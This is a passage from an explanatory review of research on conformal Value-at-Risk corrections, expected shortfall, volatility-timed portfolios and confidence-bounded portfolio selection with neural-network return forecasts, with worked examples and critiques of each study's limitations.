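A conformal margin can correct the number of exceptions without making the limits adjust to new information. Schmitt used the dynamic quantile test, a regression that checks whether earlier exceptions and other past information predict the next exception. With historical simulation, at most one of the 16 portfolios passed under any method. With GARCH, four passed before the correction and 13 passed after the time-weighted correction. A bank should therefore start with a model that follows volatility and use the conformal margin to correct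 the remaining error.

### How far to trust a volatility measure

A margin that grows in a crisis requires a measure of current volatility, which may itself react too slowly. Zhong (2026), in *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk*, studied how much the margin should depend on this measure. The margin is a constant times vᵖ, where v is measured volatility and p ranges from 0 to 1. If v triples, the margin stays the same with p = 0, grows by a factor of 1.73 with p = 0.5 and triples with p = 1.

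Zhong tested 95% VaR on six exchange-traded funds that held US shares, emerging-market shares, gold or US government bonds, with 1,730 daily forecasts for each fund. Zhong counted a day as stressed if the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility derived from option prices, was very high by recent standards and the fund was well below its recent peak. The table gives the results before and after adding a margin with p = 1. The volatility-scaled model divides past returns by a GARCH-style volatility estimate, takes the 5% quantile, and multiplies it by the latest volatility estimate.

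| Starting model | Exceptions, all days | Exceptions, stressed days | Average limit | Change in pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 6.0% → 5.0% | 17.2% → 6.2% | 1.88% → 2.08% | −8% |
| Quantile regression | 9.3% → 4.6% | 22.1% → 5.1% | 1.80% → 2.28% | −15% |
| Volatility-scaled | 5.2% → 4.7% | 6.1% → 4.0% | 2.01% → 2.15% | +2% |
| GARCH with Student's t | 4.7% → 4.7% | 14.5% → 7.6% | 3.23% → 2.36% | −23% |

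The margin helped the weak models a great deal, especially on stressed days. The volatility-scaled model without a margin had the lowest pinball loss in the table, and adding the margin raised its loss slightly. Good overall coverage again did not ensure good coverage on stressed days. The GARCH limits failed on 4.7% of all days but on 14.5% of stressed days.

The GARCH row also has the only large reduction in the average limit (27%), with no loss of overall coverage. A bank would like this result most, but the starting model was evidently poor. Before the correction, its limits averaged lower on stressed days (2.6%) than over all days (3.2%), whereas a properly working GARCH model should set higher limits under stress.

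Zhong's design also puts the starting models at a disadvantage. Zhong fits them on 504 days of data and reserves the next 378 days for choosing and calibrating the margin. The historical-simulation limits for the COVID crash in March 2020 therefore used only returns up to about September 2018. A risk manager would use more recent returns, so the improvement would probably be smaller in practice.

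To see what happens when the volatility measure fails, Zhong reduced it to 40% of its value on stressed days. For historical simulation, exceptions on those days rose from 6.2% to 8.7% with p = 1 and stayed at 7.8% with p = 0. Relying fully on the measure therefore led to fewer exceptions than not using it when the measure worked, but more when it failed. Zhong also let p vary between calm and stressed markets, but this brought little further gain.

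### Why a two-sided interval can give the wrong limit

A bank could use the lower end of a 90% prediction interval as its 95% VaR. This works only if half of the outcomes outside the interval fall below it, and 90% coverage doesn't guarantee that. In the worst case, all of them fall below it, and losses exceed the VaR 10% of the time instead of 5%.

Cuonzo and Deliu's simulations of data with a long lower tail came close to that worst case, even with adaptive conformal inference. Running the adaptive update separately for each end of the interval corrected the problem but again widened the intervals.

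Cuonzo and Deliu also tested 90% VaR on three exchange-traded funds. The data for one, which tracks the S&P 500, ran from 2018 to 2025. The data for the other two, a fund of energy shares and a fund that multiplies the daily moves of the Nasdaq-100, ran from 2019 to 2021 and included the COVID crash. GARCH and the standard two-sided conformal intervals had too many losses below the lower end and too few gains above the upper one. Separate calibration came closest to the target for all three funds and gave somewhat more cautious limits in stressed periods. Cuonzo and Deliu did not measure what this extra caution would cost a bank. Their guarantee for market data also holds only over the long run, so a bank still needs to test the limits it gets.

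Earlier work has the same problem. Fantazzini applied adaptive conformal methods to VaR for about four thousand crypto-assets, far more than the later studies covered. According to Cuonzo and Deliu, he built two-sided intervals by conformalized quantile regression and used the lower end as the VaR. His method therefore had a guarantee for the interval's total coverage but none for how often losses would exceed the VaR. It could still produce accurate limits if the underlying model already estimated the lower quantile well.

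### A test in a simulated market

Some banks need VaR within minutes, which is difficult for a portfolio of options whose values take a long time to simulate. In *Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) simulate many possible markets in advance and calculate the portfolio's loss in each. They use the results to train a quantile regression forest, a set of decision trees that estimates quantiles, to predict VaR from current prices. When new prices arrive, the forest estimates VaR almost immediately. A conformal margin, calculated from simulations not used in training, then corrects this estimate.

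The test covered one-week losses on a portfolio of 20 call options on four assets, at levels from 90% to 99.5%. The forest alone set its limits too low, though less so with more simulations. With the margin, coverage reached the target. The margin brought the estimates closer to the true VaR only at the 99.5% level. It also reduced the pinball loss, measured against the true VaR, but at the 99.5% level that loss penalises an underestimate 199 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so it strongly favours high limits.

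The simulated prices followed the same random process in training, calibration and testing, so the data were exchangeable and the conformal guarantee applied in full. The experiment shows that the margin can correct a machine-learning model's errors when the market behaves as the simulation assumes. It provides no evidence about crises, when real markets may depart from the simulation.

### Do better limits save money?

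The studies measure coverage much more often than financial outcomes. Schmitt and Zhong use the average limit as a stand-in for capital, but neither calculates a Basel capital charge.

| Study | Data | Coverage in crises | Average limit | Capital charge or trading losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt | US index and 16 share portfolios, 2018–2024 | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Zhong | Six exchange-traded funds, 2015–2025 | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
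| Cuonzo and Deliu | Three exchange-traded funds, 2018–2025 | Shown as coverage over time | Not measured | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated option portfolio | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Schmitt reports that, for the decision trees, regime-weighting required 12% less capital than time-weighting on the 16 portfolios (3.92% versus 4.47%). The same model's uncorrected limits averaged 2.44%, so both corrections would tie up more capital than no correction.

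A rough calculation from Schmitt's index results suggests that accurate limits could cost a bank more capital even after the Basel penalties. The calculation assumes that the capital charge is the average VaR times the multiplier and that each year has the average number of exceptions. The uncorrected GARCH model has about five exceptions a year, so its charge is 2.60 × 1.70 = 4.4% of the portfolio. With time-weighting, the charge is 3.25 × 1.50 = 4.9%. For the decision trees, the charge rises from 1.98 × 2.00 = 4.0% to 3.75 × 1.50 = 5.6%. The penalties are too small here because they are based mainly on a normal distribution, and the models' errors in the tail were larger than a normal distribution implies.

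A bank may still want the higher limits, to avoid losing permission to use its model or to survive a crisis. To find out whether they would reduce its losses, a researcher would have to simulate desks that cut their positions whenever they reached the limit, and compare their profits, losses and trading costs under different VaR models. A desk that sells after a crash avoids any further fall but misses any rebound. If many banks sell at once, they can push prices down further, an effect that Schmitt acknowledges leaving out.

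### Losses beyond the limit

Even an accurate VaR does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose a desk sells insurance against a rare event, earning $0.5 million on 99.2% of days and losing $50 million on the other 0.8%. Because the chance of a loss is below 1%, the 99% VaR is a gain of $0.5 million. The desk averages two exceptions a year and stays in the green zone, although it loses $50 million each time.

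Expected shortfall takes these losses into account. In the worst 2.5% of cases, the desk loses $50 million about a third of the time and earns $0.5 million otherwise, so its 97.5% expected shortfall is

(0.8 × 50 − 1.7 × 0.5) / 2.5 = $15.7 million.

Under the capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks now calculate their capital from expected shortfall. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, a summary of the reform by the consultancy Management Solutions, says this measure was chosen because it considers the size of losses as well as their likelihood. The rules use the 97.5% level, which for a normal distribution gives almost the same figure as the old 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33). For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 11% higher than the 99% VaR, so a bank whose losses have heavier tails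 needs more capital.

To estimate expected shortfall, a bank needs the shape of the distribution beyond the quantile. A conformal margin corrects only the quantile. The bank could combine the margin with a model of the tail, but the coverage guarantee would not extend to the average loss the model predicts. Schmitt, Zhong, Cuonzo and Deliu, and Wang and colleagues all tested only VaR.

Expected shortfall is also harder to check, since no error measure exists for it on its own and the relevant losses are rare. The Basel backtest still counts VaR exceptions. A bank can therefore pass it with a model that estimates the 99% quantile correctly but badly underestimates the losses beyond it, which determine the bank's capital.

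## Does forecasting the spread of returns help an investor decide how much to hold?

A VaR limit caps a position, but the investor still has to choose a size below the cap. Under the mean-variance rule, w = μ/(γσ²), the investor should hold a quarter as much if the forecast standard deviation doubles and the expected return stays the same.

A volatility forecast is a point forecast, because it gives a single number for the spread. The forecaster has to add a mean and a distribution to turn it into an interval. With the same mean and volatility, a heavy-tailed distribution would give a different interval from a normal one, but a mean-variance investor would hold the same amount of stock. Tests of volatility-based sizing therefore show whether forecasting the spread helps an investor, but give little evidence about the value of forecasting the rest of the distribution.

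### The switching fee

Researchers often express the value of a forecast as a fee, the most an investor would pay each year to switch to it from another forecast. For a mean-variance investor, the fee is the difference in utility between the two resulting portfolios, because utility is measured as a guaranteed return.

Suppose the stock market's expected excess return is always 0.6% a month. The standard deviation of that return is 3.5% in calm months, which make up 80% of months, and 8% in turbulent ones. An investor with a risk aversion of 5 can use either the long-run standard deviation of about 4.75% every month or a model that correctly forecasts whether the next month will be calm or turbulent.

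| Forecast of the spread | Weight in calm months | Weight in turbulent months | Utility per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4.75% | 53% | 53% | 1.91% |
| 3.5% or 8%, as appropriate | 98% | 19% | 2.96% |

The investor would pay up to 1.05% of the invested wealth per year for the second forecast.

That fee assumes that the expected return is 0.6% in every month. Suppose instead that investors demand more return for bearing more risk, so the expected return is 1.70% in turbulent months and 0.33% in calm ones. The average is still 0.6%, but the expected return now rises in proportion to the variance, so the best weight is 53% in every month. An investor who keeps assuming 0.6% and trades on the volatility forecasts would be 1.05% a year worse off than one who ignores them, even though the forecasts are perfect. Trading on them breaks even when expected returns are halfway between the constant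 and proportional cases, at about 1.15% in turbulent months and 0.46% in calm ones.

### Three rounds of a debate

Fleming, Kirby and Ostdiek (2001) found large benefits from volatility timing for short-horizon investors who divide their money among several asset classes. Their 2003 paper, *The economic value of volatility timing using realized volatility*, estimated that a risk-averse investor would pay a fee of 0.5% to 2% a year to estimate volatilities and correlations from intraday rather than daily returns.

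Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, used a much simpler forecast. Each month they sized a position in proportion to 1/variance, with the variance estimated from the previous month's daily returns. They applied this rule to the US stock market and to several factors, which are portfolios that buy stocks with some feature, such as a low price relative to book value, and short stocks without it. The rule reduces risk in recessions, contrary to the usual advice. They found that it raised Sharpe ratios, because expected returns did not rise in proportion to volatility.

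Their main measure was alpha, the part of a strategy's average return that its exposure to the original portfolio does not explain. According to the research service CXO Advisory, alpha before trading costs was 4.86% a year for the managed market portfolio and 12.5% for the managed momentum portfolio, which buys recent winners and shorts recent losers.

Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020), in *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*, reproduced these alphas and then asked whether an investor could have earned them. In their data, which run from 1926 to 2016, the market's excess return averaged 7.80% a year. The managed version averaged 9.55% with the same standard deviation, and its exposure to the original market was 0.63. Its alpha was therefore

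9.55% − 0.63 × 7.80% = 4.63%.

A positive alpha means that some mixture of the managed and original portfolios would have beaten the original alone, even if the managed portfolio did worse by itself. The managed value factor, for example, had an alpha of 1.87% although it earned less than the original at the same risk, 4.64% against 4.84%. For the market, the best mixture was 72% managed and 28% original, but investors could not have known those weights until the end of 2016.

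Cederburg and colleagues therefore simulated an investor who learned the mixture from past data, starting with ten years of returns and re-estimating the best holdings as new data arrived. The investor could take positions of up to five times their wealth. The fees below are for an investor with a risk aversion of 5, before trading costs. A negative fee means the investor did better without the managed version.

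| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio, original | Sharpe ratio, managed | Annual fee with hindsight | Annual fee in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.42 | 0.51 | 1.03% | −0.19% |
| Size | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.08% | −0.37% |
| Value | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35% | −0.20% |
| Momentum | 0.48 | 0.99 | 7.39% | 6.18% |
| Return on equity | 0.74 | 1.06 | 5.86% | 6.81% |
| Betting against beta | 0.77 | 1.01 | 4.63% | 4.65% |

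The gains were large and statistically significant, even in real time, for momentum, return on equity and betting against beta, which buys stocks that move little with the market and shorts those that move a lot. For the other six of the study's nine factors, including three not shown here, the real-time fee was not significantly different from zero.

The study also covered 94 other stock-picking strategies, for a total of 103. Adding the managed version lowered the real-time investor's utility in 72 of the 103. Cederburg and colleagues attribute this mainly to instability in the relationship between a managed portfolio and its original, which often made past data a poor guide to the future.

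This is a failure to learn the right mixture, not to forecast volatility. An investor could avoid the problem by holding only the managed portfolio, but that didn't reliably help either. Managed versions had higher Sharpe ratios than the originals in 53 cases and lower ones in 50. Only eight of the improvements were statistically significant, five of them among the nine momentum strategies. For the market, the rise in Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 could easily be due to chance, even with 90 years of data.

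The rule is also hard to follow in practice. The managed market position was about 0.96 times the investor's wealth in a typical month but at least 6.5 times in the calmest 1% of months, when the investor would have had to borrow more than five times their wealth. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2022), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, cite a 2020 paper by Barroso and Detzel which found that the gains disappear after trading costs. DeMiguel and his coauthors instead manage several factors together and let the weight on each one change with market volatility. Their portfolio beat a version with fixed weights out of sample and after costs. The critics' results are therefore evidence against scaling one portfolio at a time, but they don't rule out every use of volatility forecasts.

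### How good does the volatility forecast need to be?

Newer work compares volatility models by their value to investors. *Revisiting EWMA in High-Frequency-Based Portfolio Optimization* (2026) tests an exponentially weighted moving average, which estimates current volatility from past data and gives recent days the most weight. More complex models did not consistently beat it at daily and weekly horizons. It also gave investors significant utility gains after costs, because its portfolios had fairly low risk and required little trading.

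The earlier example helps explain why a simple model can be enough. If the forecast standard deviation is always 10% too low, the investor holds 1.23 times the best amount and loses about 0.16% a year in utility. That loss is small next to the 1.05% gained by telling calm months from turbulent ones. Slightly improving a fairly good forecast therefore gains the investor little, and the cost of more trading can easily cancel that gain.

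### Lower risk, better timing or calmer stocks?

A volatility forecast can help an investor in three ways. The investor can lower risk by reducing positions before volatile months. This can also improve timing if returns are lower in those months. The investor can also tilt the portfolio towards low-volatility stocks, which helps if they earn as much as volatile ones, or nearly as much.

For the US market, the gain in Moreira and Muir's test came from lower risk. Cederburg and colleagues split the 4.63% alpha into 4.87 points from the persistence of volatility and −0.24 points from the relation between past volatility and returns. Volatile months tended to follow one another, but returns after a volatile month were not lower than usual.

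In the wider set of strategies, the relation between volatility and later returns seems to have hurt the investor. Cederburg and colleagues simulated what would happen if volatility persisted as it did in the data but had no relation to later returns. In these simulations, the managed version had the higher Sharpe ratio for an average of 66 of the 103 strategies, compared with 53 in the real data, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The likely reason is that returns were somewhat higher after volatile months, so an investor who had cut positions missed part of those returns.

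*What is the Shape of the Risk-return Relation?* finds that expected stock returns rise with volatility when volatility is low or medium, but fall with it when volatility is high, as in the 2008 financial crisis. If this is right, an investor gains most by selling when volatility is extreme and may lose by reacting to smaller changes. But extreme episodes are rare, so the evidence for selling then comes from only a few crises.

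Tilting towards low-volatility stocks involves choosing between stocks rather than timing the market. *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks* (2024) sorted stocks in the US, Europe, Japan and the Asia-Pacific region by predicted volatility, using data from 1995 to 2018. Among liquid stocks, those with higher predicted volatility had lower returns, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if average returns were equal, the low-volatility stocks would be the better choice because they carry less risk.

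An investor can get much of the tilt toward low-volatility stocks without a model, by buying stocks whose prices have varied little in the past. *Volatility forecasting for low-volatility investing* (2025) tests what forecasts add, using the 500 largest US stocks. Portfolios based on volatility forecasts did significantly better than traditional benchmarks. After costs, the best ones used either an average of several models' forecasts or a regression on past volatility over several horizons, estimated for all stocks together. These gains came from selecting and weighting stocks, so they don't show that an investor should move in and out of the market.

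### Sorting on predicted volatility and return

Machine learning can forecast the mean and spread of returns for thousands of stocks at once. In a March 2025 paper, *Deep Learning of Conditional Volatility and Negative Risk-Return Relation*, Wu, Yan and Ma trained neural networks to predict both from 153 characteristics of each firm. They used seven years of data to train the models and three to choose between them, then tested the forecasts on the following year. They repeated this to get 20 years of out-of-sample tests.

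*Machine Learning Predictions of Stock Returns and Volatilities* (LeCompte) reports approximate Sharpe ratios, before trading costs, for a strategy that sorted US stocks each month, first by predicted volatility and then by predicted return. The strategy bought the tenth with the best predicted returns and shorted the tenth with the worst.

| Weighting of stocks | Sorted on predicted return only | Sorted on predicted volatility, then return |
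|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| By market value | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Sorting stocks on predicted return alone ignores risk and is likely to put volatile stocks at both ends of the ranking. Sorting on volatility first compares each stock with others of similar risk. Part of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio therefore probably comes from lower risk, and part may come from a tilt towards less volatile stocks, but the Sharpe ratios alone don't show how much each contributes.

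They also can't be taken as what an investor would have earned. An investor who can borrow freely and chooses the best position size has a utility of S²/(2γ), where S is the Sharpe ratio, so the fee for switching between two strategies is

(S₁² − S₂²) / (2γ).

With a risk aversion of 5, moving from 2.0 to 3.0 would be worth (9 − 4)/10, or 50% of wealth a year. No investor could earn that much, because equal weighting puts as much money into a tiny firm as into a giant one, and the sample excludes only stocks priced below $1 and firms worth less than $5 million. Trading the tiny firms every month would be expensive, and large orders would move their prices. Weighting by market value gives a more realistic improvement of 0.4, also before costs.

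In the quantile-network study of world markets, the apparent gain from shorting stocks with low predicted mean returns depends heavily on small, illiquid stocks. The tenth of stocks with the lowest predicted means returned an average of −2.37% a month in the full US sample, but only −0.48% among liquid stocks, which was not significantly different from zero.

Hindsight in the choice of predictors is another problem. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, point out that machine-learning strategies usually rely on predictors that researchers discovered only later, so no investor could have used them at the time. When they started instead from a broad set of signals in company accounts, their strategies still made money but did significantly worse than those in earlier studies. Hindsight probably inflates both the return-only and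 the double-sorted Sharpe ratios, and its effect on the gap between them is unclear.

### Portfolios built from the whole distribution

An investor can also choose holdings directly from forecast intervals. Huang and Hsu (2020), in *Prediction Intervals for Time Series and Their Applications to Portfolio Selection*, forecast each day's low and high prices for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index, as returns from the previous day's close. Their rule maximizes the portfolio's expected high return, subject to a limit on the average low return in bad cases. The investor can leave money in cash, so the rule also determines how much to hold in stocks overall. The resulting portfolios were cautious in 2008–2009 and aggressive in 2015–2016.

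The direction is sensible, but the rule oddly measures reward by how far a stock is forecast to rise during the day. If two stocks are both forecast to close unchanged, one after moving 1% either way during the day and the other after moving 3%, the rule assigns the second three times the reward, although an investor would have to sell at the day's peak to earn it. Only the limit on losses keeps the portfolio out of the most volatile stocks. That limit also adds up the stocks' separate risks, so it ignores the benefit of diversification.

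Lin and Taamouti (2023), in *Portfolio Selection Under Non-Gaussianity And Systemic Risk*, test more directly what the full distribution adds to the mean and variance. They trained a neural network on 577 US firms to predict quantiles of next month's return from 1,484 inputs. They joined the quantiles into a distribution for each stock and for the market, then used a statistical model of how stocks move together to simulate 30,000 possible outcomes for the month. They used these outcomes to build portfolios of 38 large financial firms, without short sales, and tested the portfolios over the period from 2000 to 2021.

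Several portfolios used the same simulated outcomes but maximized different objectives. The simplest maximized the ordinary Sharpe ratio. Another maximized a "crisis Sharpe ratio", which takes the mean and standard deviation from only the simulations where the market does very badly. A third maximized the average of the best 10% of outcomes in those crises divided by the average loss in the worst 10%, both measured relative to the market. The results below are after trading costs of 0.2%. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for crises defined as the worst 1% of market outcomes and the second for the worst 5%.

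| Portfolio | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal holdings, no forecast | 10.7% | 0.40 | 69% |
| Ordinary Sharpe ratio | 12.8% | 0.44 | 64% |
| Crisis Sharpe ratio | 12.9%; 14.3% | 0.59; 0.69 | 57%; 54% |
| Crisis tails | 17.8%; 15.8% | 0.73; 0.73 | 50%; 51% |

Using the forecasts in an ordinary mean-variance portfolio barely improved on equal holdings. Most of the later gain in the Sharpe ratio came from concentrating on crises, which requires a joint distribution for the stocks and the market. Using the tails instead of the mean and standard deviation in a crisis raised the ratio by another 0.14 under the first definition of a crisis and 0.04 under the second. By the fee formula, that step would be worth about 1.8% or 0.6% a year to an investor with a risk aversion of 5.

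Concentrating on crises seems to have mainly lowered risk, while the tail objective seems to have mainly raised returns. Dividing each annual return by its Sharpe ratio gives a rough standard deviation, which falls from about 29% for the ordinary Sharpe portfolio to 21% or 22% for the crisis versions. It then rises slightly, to between 22% and 25%, when the objective uses the tails.

Performance also depended on the model used to forecast the quantiles. With the same tail objective, a linear quantile model had Sharpe ratios of 0.63 and 0.66 after costs, compared with 0.73 for the neural network. Lin and Taamouti report that the network's forecasts passed most calibration tests. But 264 months should contain only about 13 returns below a 5% quantile, so the tests are weak evidence of accuracy in the tails, which the best portfolios relied on.

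Twenty-two years is also a short time for comparing Sharpe ratios. If two portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about 0.10. The 0.14 gain from the tails is then about one and a half standard errors from zero.

The choice of firms is a more serious weakness. Lin and Taamouti kept only firms that existed throughout 1985–2021, which excludes banks such as Washington Mutual that failed in 2008. This benefits all of the portfolios, but probably not equally. Optimising for large gains in a crisis may favour risky bank shares, and every bank in this sample survived 2008.

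## Do confidence bounds on expected returns lead to better choices of stocks?

A good volatility forecast does not protect an investor who is wrong about the average return. Chopra and Ziemba, whom Liao and colleagues cite, found that errors in estimated means affect portfolios much more than errors in estimated variances. A confidence interval for the expected return measures the uncertainty in the estimated mean, and several researchers have used such intervals to decide which stocks to hold.

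### Planning for the worst average

Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, describe an investor who puts a confidence interval around each stock's estimated expected return and values a portfolio by its lowest expected return within those intervals. This is the max-min rule again, but applied to the unknown expected return rather than to next month's outcome.

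For a single stock, let μ be the forecast excess return and q the half-width of its confidence interval. A buyer's worst case is μ − q, and a short seller's is μ + q. The best weight is therefore

w = (μ − q) / (γσ²) if μ is above q,

w = (μ + q) / (γσ²) if μ is below −q, and zero in between.

With a forecast of 1%, a standard deviation of 8% and a risk aversion of 5, the usual mean-variance weight is 0.3125. A half-width of 0.6% reduces it to 0.004/0.032 = 0.125. Once the half-width reaches 1%, the interval includes zero and the investor holds none of the stock, because neither buying nor shorting has a positive expected return in the worst case. If the standard error is 0.5%, a half-width of 0.6% corresponds to a confidence level of about 77%. At 90% the weight is about 0.055, and at 96% it is zero.

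If the forecast is right and the true average is 1%, the cautious weight of 0.125 gives a utility of 0.10% a month, compared with 0.16% for the usual weight. If the true average is only 0.2%, the cautious weight gives a utility of zero, compared with −0.09% for the usual weight.

An earlier version of *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty* contrasts this investor with a Bayesian one, who has a single prior and is neutral towards uncertainty. With a vague prior, the Bayesian adds the variance of the estimated average return to the variance of the return, which lowers the weight in the example only from 31.25% to 31.1%. A sceptical prior for the average return, normal and centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%, lowers the weight to about 16%. The weight never reaches exactly zero, however sceptical the prior is.

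Garlappi and colleagues warn in *Portfolio selection with parameter uncertainty*, a conference version of their work, that investors who ignore estimation error get extreme weights that change a lot over time and perform poorly on new data. Using estimates from conventional statistics, they found that their cautious portfolios were more stable and had higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratios than both classical and Bayesian ones. Ghysels, Qian and Raymond, in *Ambiguity with Machine Learning*, later used machine learning for a similar investor and reported a wealth gain of 33% over 1996–2019, or about 1.2% a year.

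An investor who applies the rule to a neural network needs a standard error for each forecast. Allena (2021), in *Three essays on estimation uncertainty*, was among the first to derive these standard errors, using a Bayesian method. His "Confident-high-low" portfolios buy and short only the stocks with more precise forecasts, according to the announcement of his talk, *Machine Learning Models for Return Forecasts* (UH Hewlett Packard Enterprise Data Science Institute, 2022). Liao and colleagues used a different method that requires no prior.

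### Why the usual standard error is too small

One shortcut is to treat every stock in every month as a separate observation. Suppose a model estimates the average monthly return of 1,000 stocks from 240 months of data, and each stock's noise has a standard deviation of 8%. If the 240,000 observations were independent, the standard error would be 8%/√240,000, or about 0.016%.

But when the market falls, most stocks fall with it. If the noise in any two stocks has a correlation of 0.25 within a month, the variance of the estimate is

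(8²/240) × (0.25 + 0.75/1,000) = 0.067,

and the standard error is 0.26%, about 16 times the naive figure. The term with 1,000 in it is already negligible, so another thousand stocks would not help.

Liao and colleagues use a factor model, in which each stock's return depends on a few shocks common to many stocks and on one shock of its own. They prove that the main part of the forecast error, which comes from the common shocks, is the same for a neural network as for a much simpler regression on sine and cosine curves, because both methods minimize the same squared error on the same data.

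The simple regression has a formula, so its standard error can stand in for the network's. Its forecast is a weighted sum of past returns. Let aᵢₜ be the weight on stock i's return in month t, and eᵢₜ the part of that return that the model did not explain. Then

standard error = √[Σₜ (Σᵢ aᵢₜeᵢₜ)²].

The formula adds up the weighted misses of all stocks within a month before squaring the total, so misses in the same direction reinforce each other. If 1,000 equally weighted stocks all return 4 points more than expected in one month, that month contributes 4² = 16 to the sum (before the common factor for the number of months). The naive method squares each stock's weighted miss before adding, which would give 0.016.

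The simple regression supplies only the standard error. Liao and colleagues still use the network for the forecast because it can represent more complicated relationships between a firm's characteristics and its return. The regression would miss more of these relationships, so its forecasts would be more biased. Neither standard error includes this kind of bias, which the theory assumes becomes negligible as the data grow.

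The proof also assumes that the network doesn't have far more parameters than the data can support, which excludes some of the very large models now popular in finance. It further assumes that the average reward for bearing each common risk stays constant over the whole history. If the reward for holding small companies was higher in 1960 than in 2020, for instance, the interval doesn't account for the resulting error.

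### The k-step bootstrap

The second method skips the simple regression and measures how much the network's forecast would change if history had gone differently. Retraining a network from scratch on a hundred artificial histories would take too long, so Liao and colleagues start each time from the network they already have:

1. For each month, draw one random number from a standard normal distribution and multiply every stock's unexplained return in that month by it.
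2. Add the results to the network's fitted returns to get an artificial history.
3. Train the existing network on this history for a further k passes through the data, with k = 10 in their tests.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the new forecasts around the original one to set the width of the interval.

All stocks share one random number each month, so stocks that fell together in a month still move together after the number is applied. Drawing a separate number for each stock would destroy that pattern.

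Liao and colleagues checked both methods on simulated markets with 500 stocks, 240 months and 80 characteristics. Over 1,000 simulations, the forecast errors divided by their estimated standard errors closely followed a normal distribution, as they should. When the researchers drew separate random numbers for each stock, or for each stock and month, the bootstrap greatly understated the uncertainty. The simulated markets had constant average rewards for risk, so the check does not cover changing ones.

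### A penalty on every position

With many stocks, the worst case looks hard to compute, since each average could be anywhere in its interval. Liao and colleagues show that it simplifies. For every stock the investor buys, the worst average is at the lower end of the interval, and for every stock they short, it is at the upper end. Either way, the loss is the half-width times the size of the position, so the investor maximizes

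expected return − (γ/2) × variance − Σᵢ qᵢ|wᵢ|.

The last term penalizes each stock's position in proportion to its absolute size, at rate qᵢ. Statisticians call a regression with this kind of penalty on its coefficients an adaptive lasso. Such penalties set many coefficients, here the stock positions, to exactly zero, because the full rate applies from the first dollar invested and the benefit of that dollar may be smaller. Researchers had already used lasso penalties to keep portfolios stable, usually choosing the strength by trial on past data, whereas here the confidence interval determines it.

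A stock stays out of the portfolio when

|μᵢ − γ × covariance with the portfolio| ≤ qᵢ.

An investor may skip a stock with a clearly positive forecast because it adds too much risk to existing holdings, or short one with a forecast of zero as a hedge.

The result changes if the investor has to keep all their money in stocks. With two stocks and positive weights in both, only the difference between the two intervals' half-widths matters. If the forecasts are equally uncertain, the investor holds the usual portfolio. Otherwise, the investor shifts money towards the stock with the narrower interval.

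### Separate bounds and joint regions

Liao and colleagues give each stock its own interval, so the set of possible expected returns is a box. The worst case is the corner of the box where the model has overestimated the return on every stock the investor owns and underestimated the return on every stock they have shorted. Shared shocks make that corner implausible because they tend to push the estimates for similar stocks in the same direction.

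Take two stocks with forecasts of 1.2% and 0.4%, each with a standard error of 0.5%, and let the two estimation errors have a correlation of 0.9. An investor considers buying the first and shorting the same amount of the second, for an expected gain of 0.8%. With separate 90% intervals, the worst case is

0.8% − 2 × 0.82% = −0.84%,

so the trade looks bad. But most of the error cancels between the two positions. The standard error of the difference is only 0.5% × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.22%. A joint 90% region for the two averages is an ellipse, and the worst case inside it is

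0.8% − 2.15 × 0.22% = 0.32%.

The trade is now worth making if its risk is acceptable. Garlappi and colleagues allow uncertainty to be stated jointly for all assets (the ellipse) or separately for groups of them (the box). The ellipse requires an estimate of how the errors move together, which is difficult for 1,000 stocks. The box is simpler and produces zero weights, but it is too pessimistic about hedged positions. That pessimism is probably one reason Liao and colleagues tested confidence levels of only 25%, 50% and 75%, far below the customary 90% or 95%.

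### The test on large US firms

The data cover US stocks from 1955 to 2021, with 123 characteristics per firm and an average of about 3,660 firms a month. Liao and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers on 1955–1972, used 1973–1982 to choose its settings, and retrained it every year through the out-of-sample period, 1983–2021. For the portfolios, they used the largest firms with at least 20 years of returns. In the main results, they used the larger of the formula and bootstrap estimates as each stock's standard error.

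The table gives annual Sharpe ratios. The portfolio from point forecasts is built as if each forecast were exact, and those in the last three columns are based on the worst case at the stated confidence level.

| Firms | Equal holdings | Point forecasts | 25% bounds | 50% bounds | 75% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 largest | 0.69 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 750 largest | 0.68 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
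| 1,000 largest | 0.68 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 0.95 |

Moderate bounds raised the Sharpe ratio in all three groups of firms, but it fell with the 75% bounds, which left few stocks in the portfolio. Among the 1,000 largest firms, the 75% bounds excluded 89% in a typical month, so one holding could dominate the result. That portfolio gained 39% in its best month, about 15 times its monthly standard deviation. Large gains count as risk in the Sharpe ratio, so that month alone reduced the ratio from about 1.14 to 0.95.

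The results depend on which standard error is used. With the bootstrap alone, the ratios for the 500 largest firms were 1.15, 1.10 and 1.02, so the bounds did not improve on 1.15 at any level. With the formula alone, the gain for the 750 largest firms shrank to 0.04 at the 25% level and disappeared at the 50% level. For the 1,000 largest firms, the gain remained between 0.13 and 0.18 with either method.

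### Better stocks or smaller holdings?

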